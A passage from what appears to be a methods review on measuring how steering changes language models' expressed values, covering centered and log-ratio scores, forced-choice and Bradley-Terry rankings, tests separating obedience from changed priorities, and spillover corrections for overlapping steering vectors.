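For ten values, the correlation between centered and raw scores is 0.95 when ρ is 0, 0.79 when ρ is 0.3, and 0.60 when ρ is 0.6. Centered scores are therefore a fair substitute for raw ones when the values are nearly unrelated, but a poor one when some respondents score high on everything. Measuring more values raises the correlation only slightly. When ρ is 0.3, it is 0.81 with nineteen values and cannot exceed 0.84 with any number of values.

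Centering also assumes that a point means the same on every value. Clemans took three invented measures, doubled the spread of one and halved the spread of another, then made all three ipsative. For the measure with the halved spread, the new ipsative scores correlated −0.57 with the old ones. If a model rater uses the whole scale for achievement but gives nearly every text a 3 or 4 for tradition, researchers should address that difference in spread before centering.

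### Regression, factor analysis and reliability

A regression with all *K* centered scores as predictors has no unique solution, because each score is minus the sum of the others. Some software automatically drops one. The choice of which score to drop changes the coefficients but not the predictions. Batista-Foguet, Ferrer-Rosell and colleagues (2015), in *An Alternative Approach to Analyze Ipsative Data. Revisiting Experiential Learning Theory*, point out that when one component can rise only if another falls, a coefficient cannot be read in the usual way, as the effect of one predictor with everything else constant. If the researcher leaves out benevolence, for example, the coefficient for achievement describes a rise in achievement matched by an equal fall in benevolence.

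Centering also usually loses information. In Clemans's student data, the multiple correlation between the six tests and university grades was 0.59 with the original scores and 0.47 with ipsative ones. The social studies test alone had a correlation of 0.53, higher than that of all six ipsative scores combined. A researcher can recover the lost information by using *K* − 1 centered scores together with the profile mean, since these contain the same information as the *K* raw scores.

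Correlations with a single outcome can mislead too. The covariances between an outcome and all the centered scores must sum to zero, so if every raw score is positively related to the outcome, some centered scores must be negatively related to it. Mechanical knowledge had almost no correlation with the students' grades (−0.02), but in ipsative form its correlation was −0.37, which could be misread as evidence that mechanical knowledge harms grades. Similarly, if users in a steering study were more satisfied with answers that expressed any value strongly, centering could make some values appear to reduce satisfaction.

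Centering also causes problems for factor analysis, because it removes most of the first factor. Clemans found that the covariances of the ipsative scores were almost identical to the original correlations after the first common factor was removed. In 1991 Saville and Willson defended the factor analysis of ipsative scales and called these scales equally valid alternatives to normative ones. Cornwell and Dunlap (1994), in *On the Questionable Soundness of Factoring Ipsative Data*, disputed this with theoretical and real data. The objection is hard to avoid for steering, because centering removes any general rise in scores, so the centered scores can't show whether one occurred.

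Centering also makes reliability, the share of variation in a score that is not error, harder to interpret. Classical test theory assumes that errors are independent, but each centered score contains some of the error from every other rating. Suppose each raw score combines a part specific to the value (variance 1), a part common to all values (0.5) and independent error (0.5). Its reliability is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Centering removes the common part and shrinks the other two by the same proportion, so reliability falls to 1/1.5, or 0.67. If the common part was a habit of agreeing, the raw scores were more reliable only because they also measured that habit consistently.

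These losses concern a given set of ratings, and an instrument that produces ipsative scores directly may still outperform a rating scale. Clemans reports a comparison by Talbott in which the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a forced-choice test, predicted eight of ten outcomes better than direct ratings of the same traits. *It's All Relative* (Chawota, 2026) found that forced-choice personality tests with more ipsative scores had lower construct validity, but that faking shifted their average scores less.

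### Log-ratios for counts and shares

Geologists have a similar problem with the minerals in a rock, whose percentages must sum to 100. In 1982 the statistician John Aitchison proposed analysing the logarithms of the ratios between the parts, a method now called compositional data analysis. It suits the counts of value words that Fischer and colleagues took from ChatGPT's answers. In this invented example, steering doubles the number of words for achievement and changes nothing else.

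| Value | Words before | Words after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 12 | 12 | 50% | 40% |
| Security | 6 | 6 | 25% | 20% |
| Achievement | 6 | 12 | 25% | 40% |

The shares of benevolence and security fall, although the model used words for both values as often as before. The log-ratio of benevolence to security is ln(12/6) = 0.69 both times, so their relative frequency did not change. The log-ratio of achievement to benevolence rises from −0.69 to 0. If the text had been twice as long with the same mixture of words, no log-ratio would have changed.

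Another advantage of ratios is that the ratio of two components stays the same when a researcher adds or removes others, while their shares change (Greenacre, 2021). Without security in the example, benevolence would have started at 67% instead of 50%. *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data* (2026) adds that this matters less when the data include every component. Researchers can compare shares between two studies that both count words for all ten of Schwartz's values, but not between a study of four values and a study of ten.

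Fully describing a set of *K* components requires *K* − 1 log-ratios. Batista-Foguet and colleagues recommend choosing them by dividing the components into meaningful groups, then dividing those groups again. For values, the first log-ratio could compare personal with social values, and later ones could compare achievement with power or benevolence with universalism. Log-ratios still measure values only relative to each other, so they can't show that one model expresses a value more strongly than another does.

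Log-ratios do not suit ordinary ratings, for which differences are the better choice. *Thurstonian Scaling of Compositional Questionnaire Data* (Brown, 2016) uses log-ratios for questionnaires in which people divide up points, and assumes that zero points means no value at all and that twice the points means twice the value. On the PVQ, the lowest answer is 1, and nobody claims that a 6 is three times a 2. In model A, Power and Benevolence both rose by 0.8, so the difference between them stayed the same, but their log-ratio changed by 0.17. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, that change would be 0.38.

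Zeros need care even in counts, because a ratio with zero has no usable logarithm. Analysts usually replace each zero with a number between zero and one and reduce the other counts slightly to keep the total. The choice of number can greatly change the result. If an answer has eight words for achievement and none for tradition, the log-ratio of achievement to tradition is about 2.5 when 0.65 replaces the zero and about 4.4 when 0.1 does. Brown therefore recommends checking how much the results depend on the replacement, particularly when there are many zeros.

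## Making the model choose between values

A forced choice removes the general level of the scores while the model is answering, rather than afterward as centering and log-ratios do. For example, a respondent who tends to agree can't agree with both "Success matters to this person" and "Safety matters to this person" when asked which description fits better.

Suppose the respondent picks whichever statement would have got the higher rating. In the factor model for questionnaire answers, each rating includes the same acquiescence term *a*, so the choice between statements 1 and 2 depends on

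*x*₁ − *x*₂ = (τ₁ − τ₂) + (λ₁*v*₁ − λ₂*v*₂) + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)

and *a* cancels. If the two loadings are equal, an increase in the importance of both values cancels too. In the invented example with models A and B, steering raised Achievement by 1.0 in both. Model A would still usually choose Benevolence over Achievement, because Benevolence is 0.8 points ahead. Model B would choose Achievement slightly more often than not.

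### Ratings or rankings

Psychologists debated whether people should rank or rate values long before language models existed. Most early research on values used rankings, as in Milton Rokeach's Value Survey of 1973, but ratings later became more common. Lee, Soutar and Louviere summarise the debate in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*. Ratings are easier for respondents, allow longer lists, let people reject a value outright and have better statistical properties. But people rate most values as important, so the ratings differ little from one value to another. Rankings and ratings give a similar average order of values, though the correlations between values differ.

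Schwartz's older questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, combines choosing with rating. Respondents first pick their most important value and the one most opposed to their principles, then rate the rest on a scale from −1 to 7. Lee and colleagues compared it with best-worst scaling, in which people see small sets of values and choose the most and least important in each. A value's score is the number of times a person chose it as most important minus the number of times they chose it as least important, with the difference divided by the number of times it appeared. In an online panel in Western Australia, 202 people completed the survey and 404 the best-worst task, which took 12 minutes less on average.

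Four of the ten values had the same average rating, 4.36, but their best-worst scores ranged from 0.06 for security to 0.18 for self-direction. The order of the values around Schwartz's circle correlated with the predicted order at 0.99 using best-worst scores and 0.73 using ratings. However, this comparison used raw ratings, as Schwartz recommends for such maps, so best-worst scaling may have done better because it removes the general level.

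A comparison with behaviour supports that explanation. The researchers correlated the ten values with how often people engaged in twenty behaviours, two for each value. A good measure should produce few significant correlations between a value and behaviours that belong to distant parts of the circle. Raw ratings produced 55 such correlations, ratings corrected for each person's mean produced 7, and best-worst scores produced 8. Best-worst scores sum to zero for each person, since every "most" comes with a "least", so they share the limits of centred scores.

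### Calculating strengths from wins

The Bradley-Terry model turns choices between pairs into a single scale. It gives each value a positive strength *s* and assumes that

probability of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Suppose a model answers 30 questions about each pair of three values, before and after steering toward achievement.

| Pair | Wins before | Wins after |
|---|---|---|
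| Benevolence – Security | 20 – 10 | 20 – 10 |
| Security – Achievement | 20 – 10 | 10 – 20 |
| Benevolence – Achievement | 24 – 6 | 15 – 15 |

To find the strengths, a computer starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces each strength with

total wins / sum over rivals of [questions / (own strength + rival's strength)]

until the numbers stop changing. Before steering, strengths of 4 for Benevolence, 2 for Security and 1 for Achievement satisfy this rule. Benevolence, for example, has 44 wins, and 44 / (30/6 + 30/5) is 4. After steering, strengths of 4, 2 and 4 fit, so Achievement's strength has quadrupled relative to the other two.

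Multiplying all the strengths by ten would leave every probability unchanged, so researchers can't tell from the choices whether all three values became stronger. They have to fix the scale by convention. A common one is to make the logarithms of the strengths, written θ, sum to zero. Under this convention, Benevolence falls from 0.69 to 0.23 and Security from 0 to −0.46, although the choices between them did not change. The difference in θ between two values doesn't depend on the convention. Achievement minus Benevolence rises from −1.39 to 0.

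Decisiveness also affects these differences. If steering makes a model choose its existing favourites more consistently, all the gaps in θ widen but the ranking stays the same. An increase in the target's θ is therefore stronger evidence of a new priority when the target also moves above values that used to rank higher.

### When one ranking does not fit

Researchers can also check the model's predictions. If Benevolence beats Security two times out of three, and Security beats Achievement equally often, the model predicts that Benevolence will beat Achievement four times out of five. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested predictions of this kind on seven open-weight language models, which chose between jokes, between people to sacrifice in a traffic accident, and between cities or isotopes in factual comparisons.

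For almost every combination of model and task, the choices were more inconsistent than a single ranking with random noise could produce. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The inconsistencies remained after the researchers controlled for the wording of the prompt and the order of the options. Mixtures of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. One ranking was enough to describe the choices of Google's Gemma 4 31B in the accident dilemmas, while describing those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took the equivalent of almost five.

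The same problem could affect a steering study, although none of these tasks concerned Schwartz's values. A model might put achievement first when a question is about work and last when it is about family. Its overall ranking would then depend on how many questions of each kind the researchers asked. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that, when preferences depend on an unobserved context, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their average chance of winning if all pairs are equally likely to appear. When the pairs were not equally likely, the ranking differed from the order given by this average in 107 of the paper's 153 conditions. A steering study should therefore ask the same questions before and after steering, and report results separately for different kinds of situation.

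### Recovering the level from choices

Bradley-Terry strengths describe one model's priorities but not how strongly it holds them compared with another model. In 2011 the psychometricians Anna Brown and Alberto Maydeu-Olivares published the Thurstonian item response model, which recovers normative scores from forced choices. It assumes that each statement has a utility for the respondent, meaning how well the statement seems to fit, and that the respondent picks the statement with the higher utility.

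Okada and colleagues use a version for graded answers, in which the respondent marks how much better one statement fits than the other. The utility of statement *j* is

*u*ⱼ = *a*ⱼθ

Here θ is the respondent's level on the trait that the statement measures, and *a*ⱼ is how strongly the statement depends on that trait, with a negative sign for reversed statements. The answer depends on (*u*_right − *u*_left)/√2 and on thresholds specific to the pair. The thresholds absorb any difference in appeal that is the same for all respondents. A program estimates the traits and the statements' properties together from many respondents' answers.

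If every statement were positive and had the same *a*, only differences between traits would matter, and the general level would still be lost. Pairing an ordinary statement with a reversed one helps to recover the general level. The table shows how three changes affect the difference in utility (left minus right) when *a* is 1 or −1.

| Change | "Success matters" or "Safety matters" | "Success matters" or "Does not care about safety" |
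|---|---|---|
| Every statement appeals more by 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement and security both rise by 1 | 0 | +2 |
| Only achievement rises by 1 | +1 | +1 |

The second pair detects a rise in both values without being affected by acquiescence. PVQ ratings can't distinguish such a rise from acquiescence. Unequal loadings can also provide some information about the level, but a questionnaire that relies on them needs precise loading estimates.

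The method needs several statements per value, paired with statements about many different values, and enough respondents to estimate the statements' properties. A single steered model is only one respondent, so Okada and colleagues gave each model fifty personas. A researcher could instead take the statements' properties from earlier studies of people, but Fu, Kyllonen and Tan (2024) point out in *From Likert to Forced Choice* that users of forced-choice questionnaires commonly assume these properties are the same as in rating questionnaires. A steering study would also have to assume that steering doesn't change them.

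Reversed statements bring back the problem of social desirability. "Does not care about safety" sounds worse than "Success matters", so a model that favours desirable-sounding answers would choose "Success matters" whatever its values, and its scores for both achievement and security would rise. To avoid this, Okada and colleagues had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of personality statements from 1 to 9. An optimisation program then selected thirty pairs of statements whose ratings differed by at most 0.18.

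With these pairs, an instruction to make a good impression shifted the scores significantly in only four of 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with all 45 for ratings. The forced choices were somewhat worse at recovering the personality assigned to each persona, although most correlations were at least 0.50. Part of the loss may come from having only thirty answers instead of sixty. Values may be harder to match in this way, because a reversed statement about benevolence is rarely attractive.

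### Forced choice and ratings compared

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats on six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The models either rated 120 personality statements from 1 to 7 or ranked them in blocks of three. The statements in a block belonged to different traits and differed by at most two points in desirability on a ten-point scale, a much looser match than in the study by Okada and colleagues. Each block appeared in all six possible orders. The top-ranked statement scored 1, the middle one 0 and the last −1, with the signs switched for reversed statements.

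Forced choice separated traits that had nearly equal ratings. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were rated almost the same, but conscientiousness was clearly higher in most models' rankings. Extraversion was much lower in the rankings than in the ratings. Li and colleagues argue that the lower figure is closer to what the models are like, since a model has no need for parties or friends. This is a judgement about plausibility, because the study had no behavioural data to compare with the scores.

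They also report that forced choice was more consistent in five of the six models. GPT-4o's consistency index was 0.92 with forced choice and 0.73 with ratings, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 0.82 and 0.33. But the two indexes measure different things. The forced-choice index measures how often a model keeps two statements in the same order when their positions change, and a model choosing at random would average about 0.66 on it. The ratings index compares answers to ordinary and reversed items.

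Llama's 0.33 on the ratings index corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 points between ordinary items and rescored reversed items. A model would produce this gap if it answered about 6.3 to every item, or about 1.7 to every item. The index doesn't show which of these is closer to Llama's behaviour, but either would distort the results of a questionnaire without reversed items.

### Ranking texts against anchors

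*VALUEFLOW* applies ranking to free text. For each value, several models compared 10,000 texts in pairs, judging which text supported the value more. The paper combines these judgments with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two items, and converts the results to a scale from −10 to 10. To score a new answer, a model rater ranks it among five of these texts, called anchors, three times, with different anchors each time. The anchors' scores are fixed, so the answer's position among them determines its score.

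The authors compared ranking with direct ratings of the same texts.

| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models' scores for one text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Scores that changed sign between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Pairs of texts in the same order as human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Some of the fall in variance may come from the conversion to the new scale, which divides by the most extreme score and can leave most texts near the middle. The last row doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the texts.

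This method corrects for a lenient rater, who would be equally lenient toward the anchors. Scores can still rise for all ten values at once, because each comparison concerns only one value. If steering makes an answer more emphatic, for example, the answer may beat more anchors for every value. Each value also has its own scale, so scoring 5 for achievement and 4 for benevolence doesn't mean that achievement has the higher priority. The method therefore measures value expression, with less noise than direct ratings.

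### Rankings from conflict questions

In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, a researcher named Tim ranked values by having models answer questions in which two values conflict. The 43,960 questions came from a dataset by Jifan Zhang and colleagues and covered 3,302 values, including "copyright respect" and "dramatic craft". A language model scored each answer on the two conflicting values, and a Bradley-Terry model combined these scores into a ranking of values for each model tested. An extra term in the Bradley-Terry model accounted for questions whose wording favoured one value.

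Both scores come from the same answer, so anything that raises them equally doesn't change which value wins. But a value can win without being strongly expressed. One question, about how the police recover deleted files in a child abuse case, was meant to set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. The rater gave its answer 2 out of 6 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so legal justice won.

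Tim tested the rankings by fitting them to 90% of the questions and predicting the winners in the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. A stable ranking therefore predicted some models' choices well and others' only slightly better than chance.

A harder test used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model holds a long conversation with another and rates how much the other shows each value. For twenty pairs of values and four models, the higher-ranked value was also more likely to score higher in the conversation. These pairs were chosen because the rankings predicted strong preferences, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for values ranked close together. The rankings were less reliable for comparing models, predicting which of two models would favour a value more for some pairs of models but not for others.

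The gaps between values also differed a lot between models. "Dramatic craft" was 1.73 ahead of "narrative restraint" in GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 ahead in Grok-4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps imply that dramatic craft would win 85% of the time in GPT-4.1-mini and 99.9% of the time in Grok-4. A ranking would show that both models prefer dramatic craft, but not that Grok-4 does so much more consistently.

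Tim also tried to predict refusals by rewriting borderline requests to mention values that a model ranked highly, but this generally had no effect. In one request, the user asked why women are terrible drivers. The rewrite added a boast about a calculus exam, to appeal to Grok-4's high ranking of "academic excellence". A mention of academic success gives a model little reason to answer such a request, so the result is weak evidence against the rankings. The lack of effect may mean only that rules about refusals override other priorities.

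### Order, appeal and indifference

A model may tend to choose whichever option comes first. Researchers can ask every question in both orders, or estimate the effect of position. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by people's choices between data analyses, adds a term for position to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a model chooses achievement 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average, 0.22, is the preference for achievement, and half their difference, 0.63, is the preference for the first position. The model favours achievement only slightly, and an experiment with one fixed order could have found a preference for or against it, depending on which option came first.

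Position can affect a rater too. *VALUEFLOW* swapped the order of texts at random and found that several raters clearly favoured one position. It used Gemma 3 27B as its rater because that model's choices were closest to an even split between positions.

A model's choice in a dilemma can depend more on the stakes than on how it ranks the values. A model that helps an injured rival instead of finishing a race may do so because an injury is serious, not because it generally ranks benevolence above achievement. Using the same dilemmas before and after steering partly solves this problem. But if all the dilemmas are very one-sided, steering may change the model's priorities without changing any of its choices. A useful set therefore includes some dilemmas on which the unsteered model is close to evenly divided.

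Forced choice also hides when a model is indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to compare sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and allowed them to answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. The paper then compared the ranking from the remaining answers with forced choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.7, but it was about 0.2 when the model also had to choose in the abstract comparisons.

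Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well had the opposite effect. Many models rarely chose between the values, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. A steering study could ask each question both with and without a neutral option. If steering changes the forced choices but the model still answers "depends" when that option is available, the new priority is probably weak or limited to certain situations.

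### Obedience or a changed priority

None of these formats can show whether a model chooses power because it now values power more or because a prompt told it to. Matching the options for desirability doesn't help. With Okada and colleagues' matched pairs, an instruction to look good had little effect on the answers, but the answers still followed the personality assigned in the prompt, as the researchers intended. In the conflict study by Zhang and colleagues, a value named as the supreme principle came first in all twenty cases, which is what obedience would produce.

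Models do not always follow the values a prompt gives them. *VALUEFLOW* includes a prompt that describes the model as a person who strongly rejects the well-being of those close to them, then asks whether to give money to charity or keep it for a luxury. Seven of ten models kept the money, Phi-4 suggested dividing it, Qwen3 donated it, and Claude 4 Sonnet declined to play the role. In *RobotValues*, a benchmark of household robots facing value conflicts, stated priorities influenced the models' choices but sometimes did not override their default preferences.

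Long instructions seem to be harder to follow. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking of sixteen values in its system prompt, its choices in dilemmas often moved further from that ranking. They cite earlier work in which prompting improved alignment by about 23% for three values but only about 4% for six. So obedience is a particularly plausible explanation when a prompt names a single value, as in most steering experiments.

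Obedience is enough in some cases, such as an app that always includes the user's priorities in the prompt. But a claim that steering changed the model's own priorities requires more evidence. The table gives four tests for a model steered toward achievement.

| Test | If the model is only obeying | If achievement has gained priority |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction and start a new conversation | Choices return to the baseline | Choices still favour achievement |
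| Describe the options as actions, without value words | The effect may shrink or disappear | The effect remains |
| Add a prompt that favours benevolence | Choices match those of the unsteered model with the same prompt | Achievement still wins more often than in the unsteered model |
| Add a prompt that favours tradition | Tradition may gain more than in the unsteered model | Tradition gains no more than in the unsteered model |

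Steering by prompt fails the first test almost by definition, and an activation vector has no effect once researchers switch it off. Only a change in the weights, such as fine-tuning, can last without further intervention. For prompts and activation vectors, researchers can still use the remaining tests to see how far the effect extends while the steering is active.

The third test can also measure how much of the steering effect remains when the prompt opposes it. Suppose steering reduces Benevolence's share of wins over Achievement from 80% to 50%, as in the three-value example, a change of 1.39 in log-odds. If, with a prompt favouring Benevolence, the share is 90% in the unsteered model and 70% in the steered one, the change is 1.35, so almost the whole effect remains. If both models chose Benevolence 90% of the time, the prompt would have cancelled the effect.

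The fourth test checks for a general increase in compliance. This is a particular concern for vectors extracted with prompts, since Han and colleagues found that they share a direction that makes models more likely to follow instructions. A model steered along this direction might become more likely to choose whichever value a prompt names, whether achievement or tradition.

A model fine-tuned on hundreds of dilemmas may learn to pick the ambitious option whenever it sees a dilemma, without giving achievement more weight elsewhere. Testing it on more dilemmas of the same form would not reveal this. Long conversations like those in Tim's study would be a better test, particularly if the conflict between values arises gradually and the user never asks the model to choose.

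## Testing whether steering moved only its target

Researchers can also test directly whether steering was selective by comparing the target's change with the changes in other values. The result depends on which other values they score and how they expect those values to behave. An unrelated value should not change, but Schwartz's theory predicts that the target's neighbours will rise with it.

### Target effect and spillover

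Pan and colleagues propose a measure called the net steering effect. A model answers each question twice, once with steering and once without. For every value in the study, the language model DeepSeek-Chat judges which answer emphasizes that value more. The target effect is the percentage of questions on which the steered answer wins for the target value, with a tie counting as half a win. Spillover is the average of the same percentage over the other values.

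net steering effect = target effect − spillover

For both percentages, 50% means no change. If steering raised every value equally, both would exceed 50% by the same amount and the net steering effect would be zero.

The target's score minus the mean of the other values equals the target's centered score multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1), where *K* is the number of values scored. Pan and colleagues score four values, so the factor is 4/3. In their main result, the target effect was 56.8% and spillover to the other three values averaged 42.9%. The mean over all four values is then 46.4%, and the target's centered score is 10.4 points. Multiplying by 4/3 gives 13.9, which matches the reported 14.0 apart from rounding.

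Like a centered score, the net steering effect can be positive when the target has not risen. When Pan and colleagues steered a model toward concern for future generations, the steered answers won on that value only 48.8% of the time. They won even less often on the other three values (46.0%), so the net effect was still positive, at 2.7 points. Anyone who reports a net steering effect should also report the win rates on the target and on the other values.

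The measure also counts wins regardless of their size. About half of the judge's verdicts in the main experiment were ties, so a target effect of 57% could mean that steering changed a few answers a lot or many answers slightly. Pan and colleagues chose comparisons because ratings from 0 to 10 were too coarse for their data. Steering strength explained less than 3% of the variance in those ratings.

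### Correcting for overlapping vectors

The experiments use climate questions from StackExchange and four values: scientific accuracy, technology and economic efficiency, social justice, and duties to future generations. To get a vector for each value, the researchers averaged a model's activations under a prompt that gave it a persona holding that value, then subtracted the average under a neutral prompt. Because the second prompt is neutral, each vector also includes whatever is common to all value-laden text.

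The vectors overlap strongly. In Llama 3.2 3B, their cosine similarities range from 0.54 (accuracy and social justice) to 0.87 (social justice and future generations). Pan and colleagues collect these similarities in an overlap matrix *G*, known in mathematics as a Gram matrix. If every vector *d* has length 1, its entries are

*G*ᵢⱼ = *d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ

Adding *d*ᵢ to the activations also moves them by *G*ᵢⱼ along *d*ⱼ. Steering toward social justice therefore moves the activations 87% as far along the vector for future generations as along the vector for social justice.

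To cancel this movement, the researcher can subtract some of the second vector. For two vectors with overlap *c*, the right combination is

(*d*₁ − *c* *d*₂) / (1 − *c*²)

Adding the vector (*d*₁ − *c* *d*₂)/(1 − *c*²) produces a movement of (1 − *c*²)/(1 − *c*²), or 1, along *d*₁ and (*c* − *c*)/(1 − *c*²), or 0, along *d*₂. With an overlap of 0.87, the researcher adds 4.1 times the first vector and subtracts 3.6 times the second. For any number of values, the researcher lists the desired movements in *w* and calculates how much of each vector to add as α = *G*⁻¹*w*, where *G* is the matrix of overlaps between the vectors. The movements are then *G*α = *GG*⁻¹*w* = *w*.

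The guarantee covers only the activations at one layer. Later layers can still turn a movement along one vector into text that expresses several values, so the researchers had to test the correction on the model's answers. The results below are for vectors from persona prompts.

| Model | Correction | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
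| Llama 3.2 3B | Yes | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 50.2% | 48.9% | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 52.9% | 48.9% | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 59.6% | 57.1% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 65.0% | 57.8% | 7.2 |

The correction raised the net steering effect on all three models. It also raised the effect from 2.5 to 14.2 points in a separate test on medical ethics, and from 6.0 to 17.8 points in a test with twelve climate values instead of four. Assigning each value's vector to a different layer, an earlier suggestion for avoiding interference, produced a net effect of only 1.5 points on Llama 3.2 3B.

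### Was there a general rise to correct?

The main experiment does not support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that uncorrected methods increase the emphasis on all values uniformly. Uncorrected spillover on Llama 3.2 3B was 49.4%, so the steered answers expressed the other three values about as much as the unsteered ones did. Across all nine steering methods in that experiment, the judge preferred the steered answer in 25.0% of its verdicts and the unsteered answer in 25.5%.

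Most of the correction's 8.1-point improvement on this model came from lower spillover into untargeted values (6.5 points), and the rest came from a higher target effect (1.6 points). On average, the corrected answers expressed the four values less than the unsteered answers did.

If the correction had only stopped the vectors from interfering, spillover should have stayed near 50%. One possible reason it fell is that answers were limited to 256 tokens, so writing more about justice left less room to discuss cost. Persona prompts had a similar effect in a test with twenty questions, where a persona raised its own value by 2.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10 and lowered the others by 0.3 on average. Researchers extracted the overlapping vectors from prompts of this kind, so a large overlap between vectors doesn't necessarily mean that the values rise together in the text.

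Qwen2.5 7B did show a general rise. Its uncorrected spillover was 57.1%, almost as high as its target effect. The correction barely changed spillover, which was then 57.8%, but raised the target effect by 5.4 points. It therefore made steering more selective on this model without removing the general rise.

Pan and colleagues also tried different steering strengths on Llama 3.2 3B with only 20 questions. Without the correction, spillover was between 63% and 65% at every strength. The main experiment used one of these strengths with 200 questions, and spillover was 49.4%. A difference of 14 points for the same model, vectors and strength suggests that the general rise depends heavily on the questions, or that 20 questions are too few to measure it.

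The correction requires larger amounts of each vector, but stronger steering seems unlikely to explain its whole advantage. In the same test, uncorrected steering at the highest strength, 45, had a net effect of 11.7 points, compared with 13.3 for corrected steering at strength 20. The small sample makes this conclusion uncertain.

Human readers and the judge disagreed about where the correction helped. The readers compared 240 pairs of answers from Llama 3.2 3B without knowing which answer was steered. On the target value, they chose the steered answer for 16 of 49 pairs (33%) with the correction and 7 of 47 (15%) without it. On the other values, they chose it for 14% of pairs with the correction and 12% without it. The correction appeared to strengthen the target value, with no sign that it weakened the others, but the difference on the target is barely larger than chance would explain.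 The percentages also leave out how often readers preferred the unsteered answer, so we can't compare them directly with the judge's win rates.

The wording of the judge's question also affected the result. Pan and colleagues had the judge compare corrected with uncorrected answers to 50 items, looking only at the target value. It chose the corrected answer 20 times when they asked which answer places more emphasis on the value, 24 times when they asked which expresses it more strongly, and 33 times when they asked which prioritises it more. We would expect this if the correction mainly changed value priority, because an answer that plays down its other considerations gives the target a higher priority without expressing it more strongly. But the sample is small, and the judge's choices on many individual items also changed with the wording.

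Prompting was about as selective as corrected steering. A plain request to emphasise the target value had a net effect of 16.9 points on the same 200 questions, not significantly different from the 14.0 points for corrected steering. The effect of prompting varied with phrasing, from 12.6 points for the plain request to 29.2 for a persona on a subset of 50 questions. Spillover stayed below 50% with all three phrasings, so these prompts did not cause a general rise either.

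### When a neighbouring value should rise

The net steering effect penalises a rise in any value other than the target, even a compatible neighbour. If a model advises somebody to compete for a promotion, for example, it would be odd for achievement to rise without power.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's design relies on such rises. They steer toward only two values at a time and expect each to move the response toward compatible neighbours and away from opposing values. An increase in a neighbour helps a user whose own profile follows the circle. It becomes a problem when the user ranks achievement high and power low, as someone might if they want to be an excellent nurse but don't want to manage a ward.

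Suppose, as a simplification, that the ten values are evenly spaced around the circle, 36° apart, and that steering changes each value by the cosine of its angle from the target. The target rises by 1, its two neighbours by 0.81 and the next two by 0.31. The remaining five fall, and the one opposite the target falls by 1. The ten changes sum to zero, so the other nine changes average −0.11, and the target's change minus that average is 1.11.

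A researcher who scored only achievement and its neighbours, power and hedonism, would get 1 − 0.81, or 0.19, from the same steering. A low net effect can therefore result from choosing comparison values that are compatible with the target. Scoring all the values avoids this problem, and studies that score only a few should include some from every side of the circle.

Pan and colleagues distinguish a mechanical side effect of overlapping vectors from a real relationship between values. They argue that a user who wants two related values to rise together can request both. Their correction worked badly for such requests when the vectors were very similar. For social justice and future generations, whose vectors overlap by 0.87, uncorrected steering had a net effect of 15.5 points and corrected steering 3.5. For accuracy and technology, with an overlap of 0.62, corrected steering did better,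 at 5.5 points compared with −0.5 for uncorrected steering. To separate two nearly parallel vectors, the correction has to add and subtract large amounts of both, even though the user wants both values to rise.

The overlap matrix alone can't show which overlaps are side effects. Two vectors may be similar because both contain a general tendency to talk about values, or because the values themselves are related. Subtracting the average of all the value vectors would remove the general tendency and keep more of the relationships between particular values, whereas the inverse of the overlap matrix removes both.

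### Steering toward each of twenty values

To test whether neighbouring values rise and opposing values fall, researchers need to steer toward each value in turn and score all the others. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steering Geometry* for Schwartz's nineteen values plus objectivity, using seven steering methods on Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The model chose between two answers to a question, one that expressed a value and one meant to be neutral about it. Accuracy was the percentage of questions on which the model chose the first kind. For each pair of values, the researchers recorded

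*T*[*b*, *b*′] = accuracy on *b*′ after steering toward *b* − accuracy on *b*′ without steering

The results form a 20-by-20 table called a transfer matrix. It has 380 entries, not counting the 20 in which the target is tested on itself.

Some vectors affect every value more than others do, and some values are easier to raise whatever the target. Abootorabi and colleagues removed both tendencies by two-way centering, which in its standard form is

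*T*[*b*, *b*′] − row mean − column mean + overall mean

This invented example has two steering targets and two other values.

| Steering toward | Power, raw | Universalism, raw | Power, centered | Universalism, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +12 | +14 | +1 | −1 |
| Benevolence | +3 | +9 | −1 | +1 |

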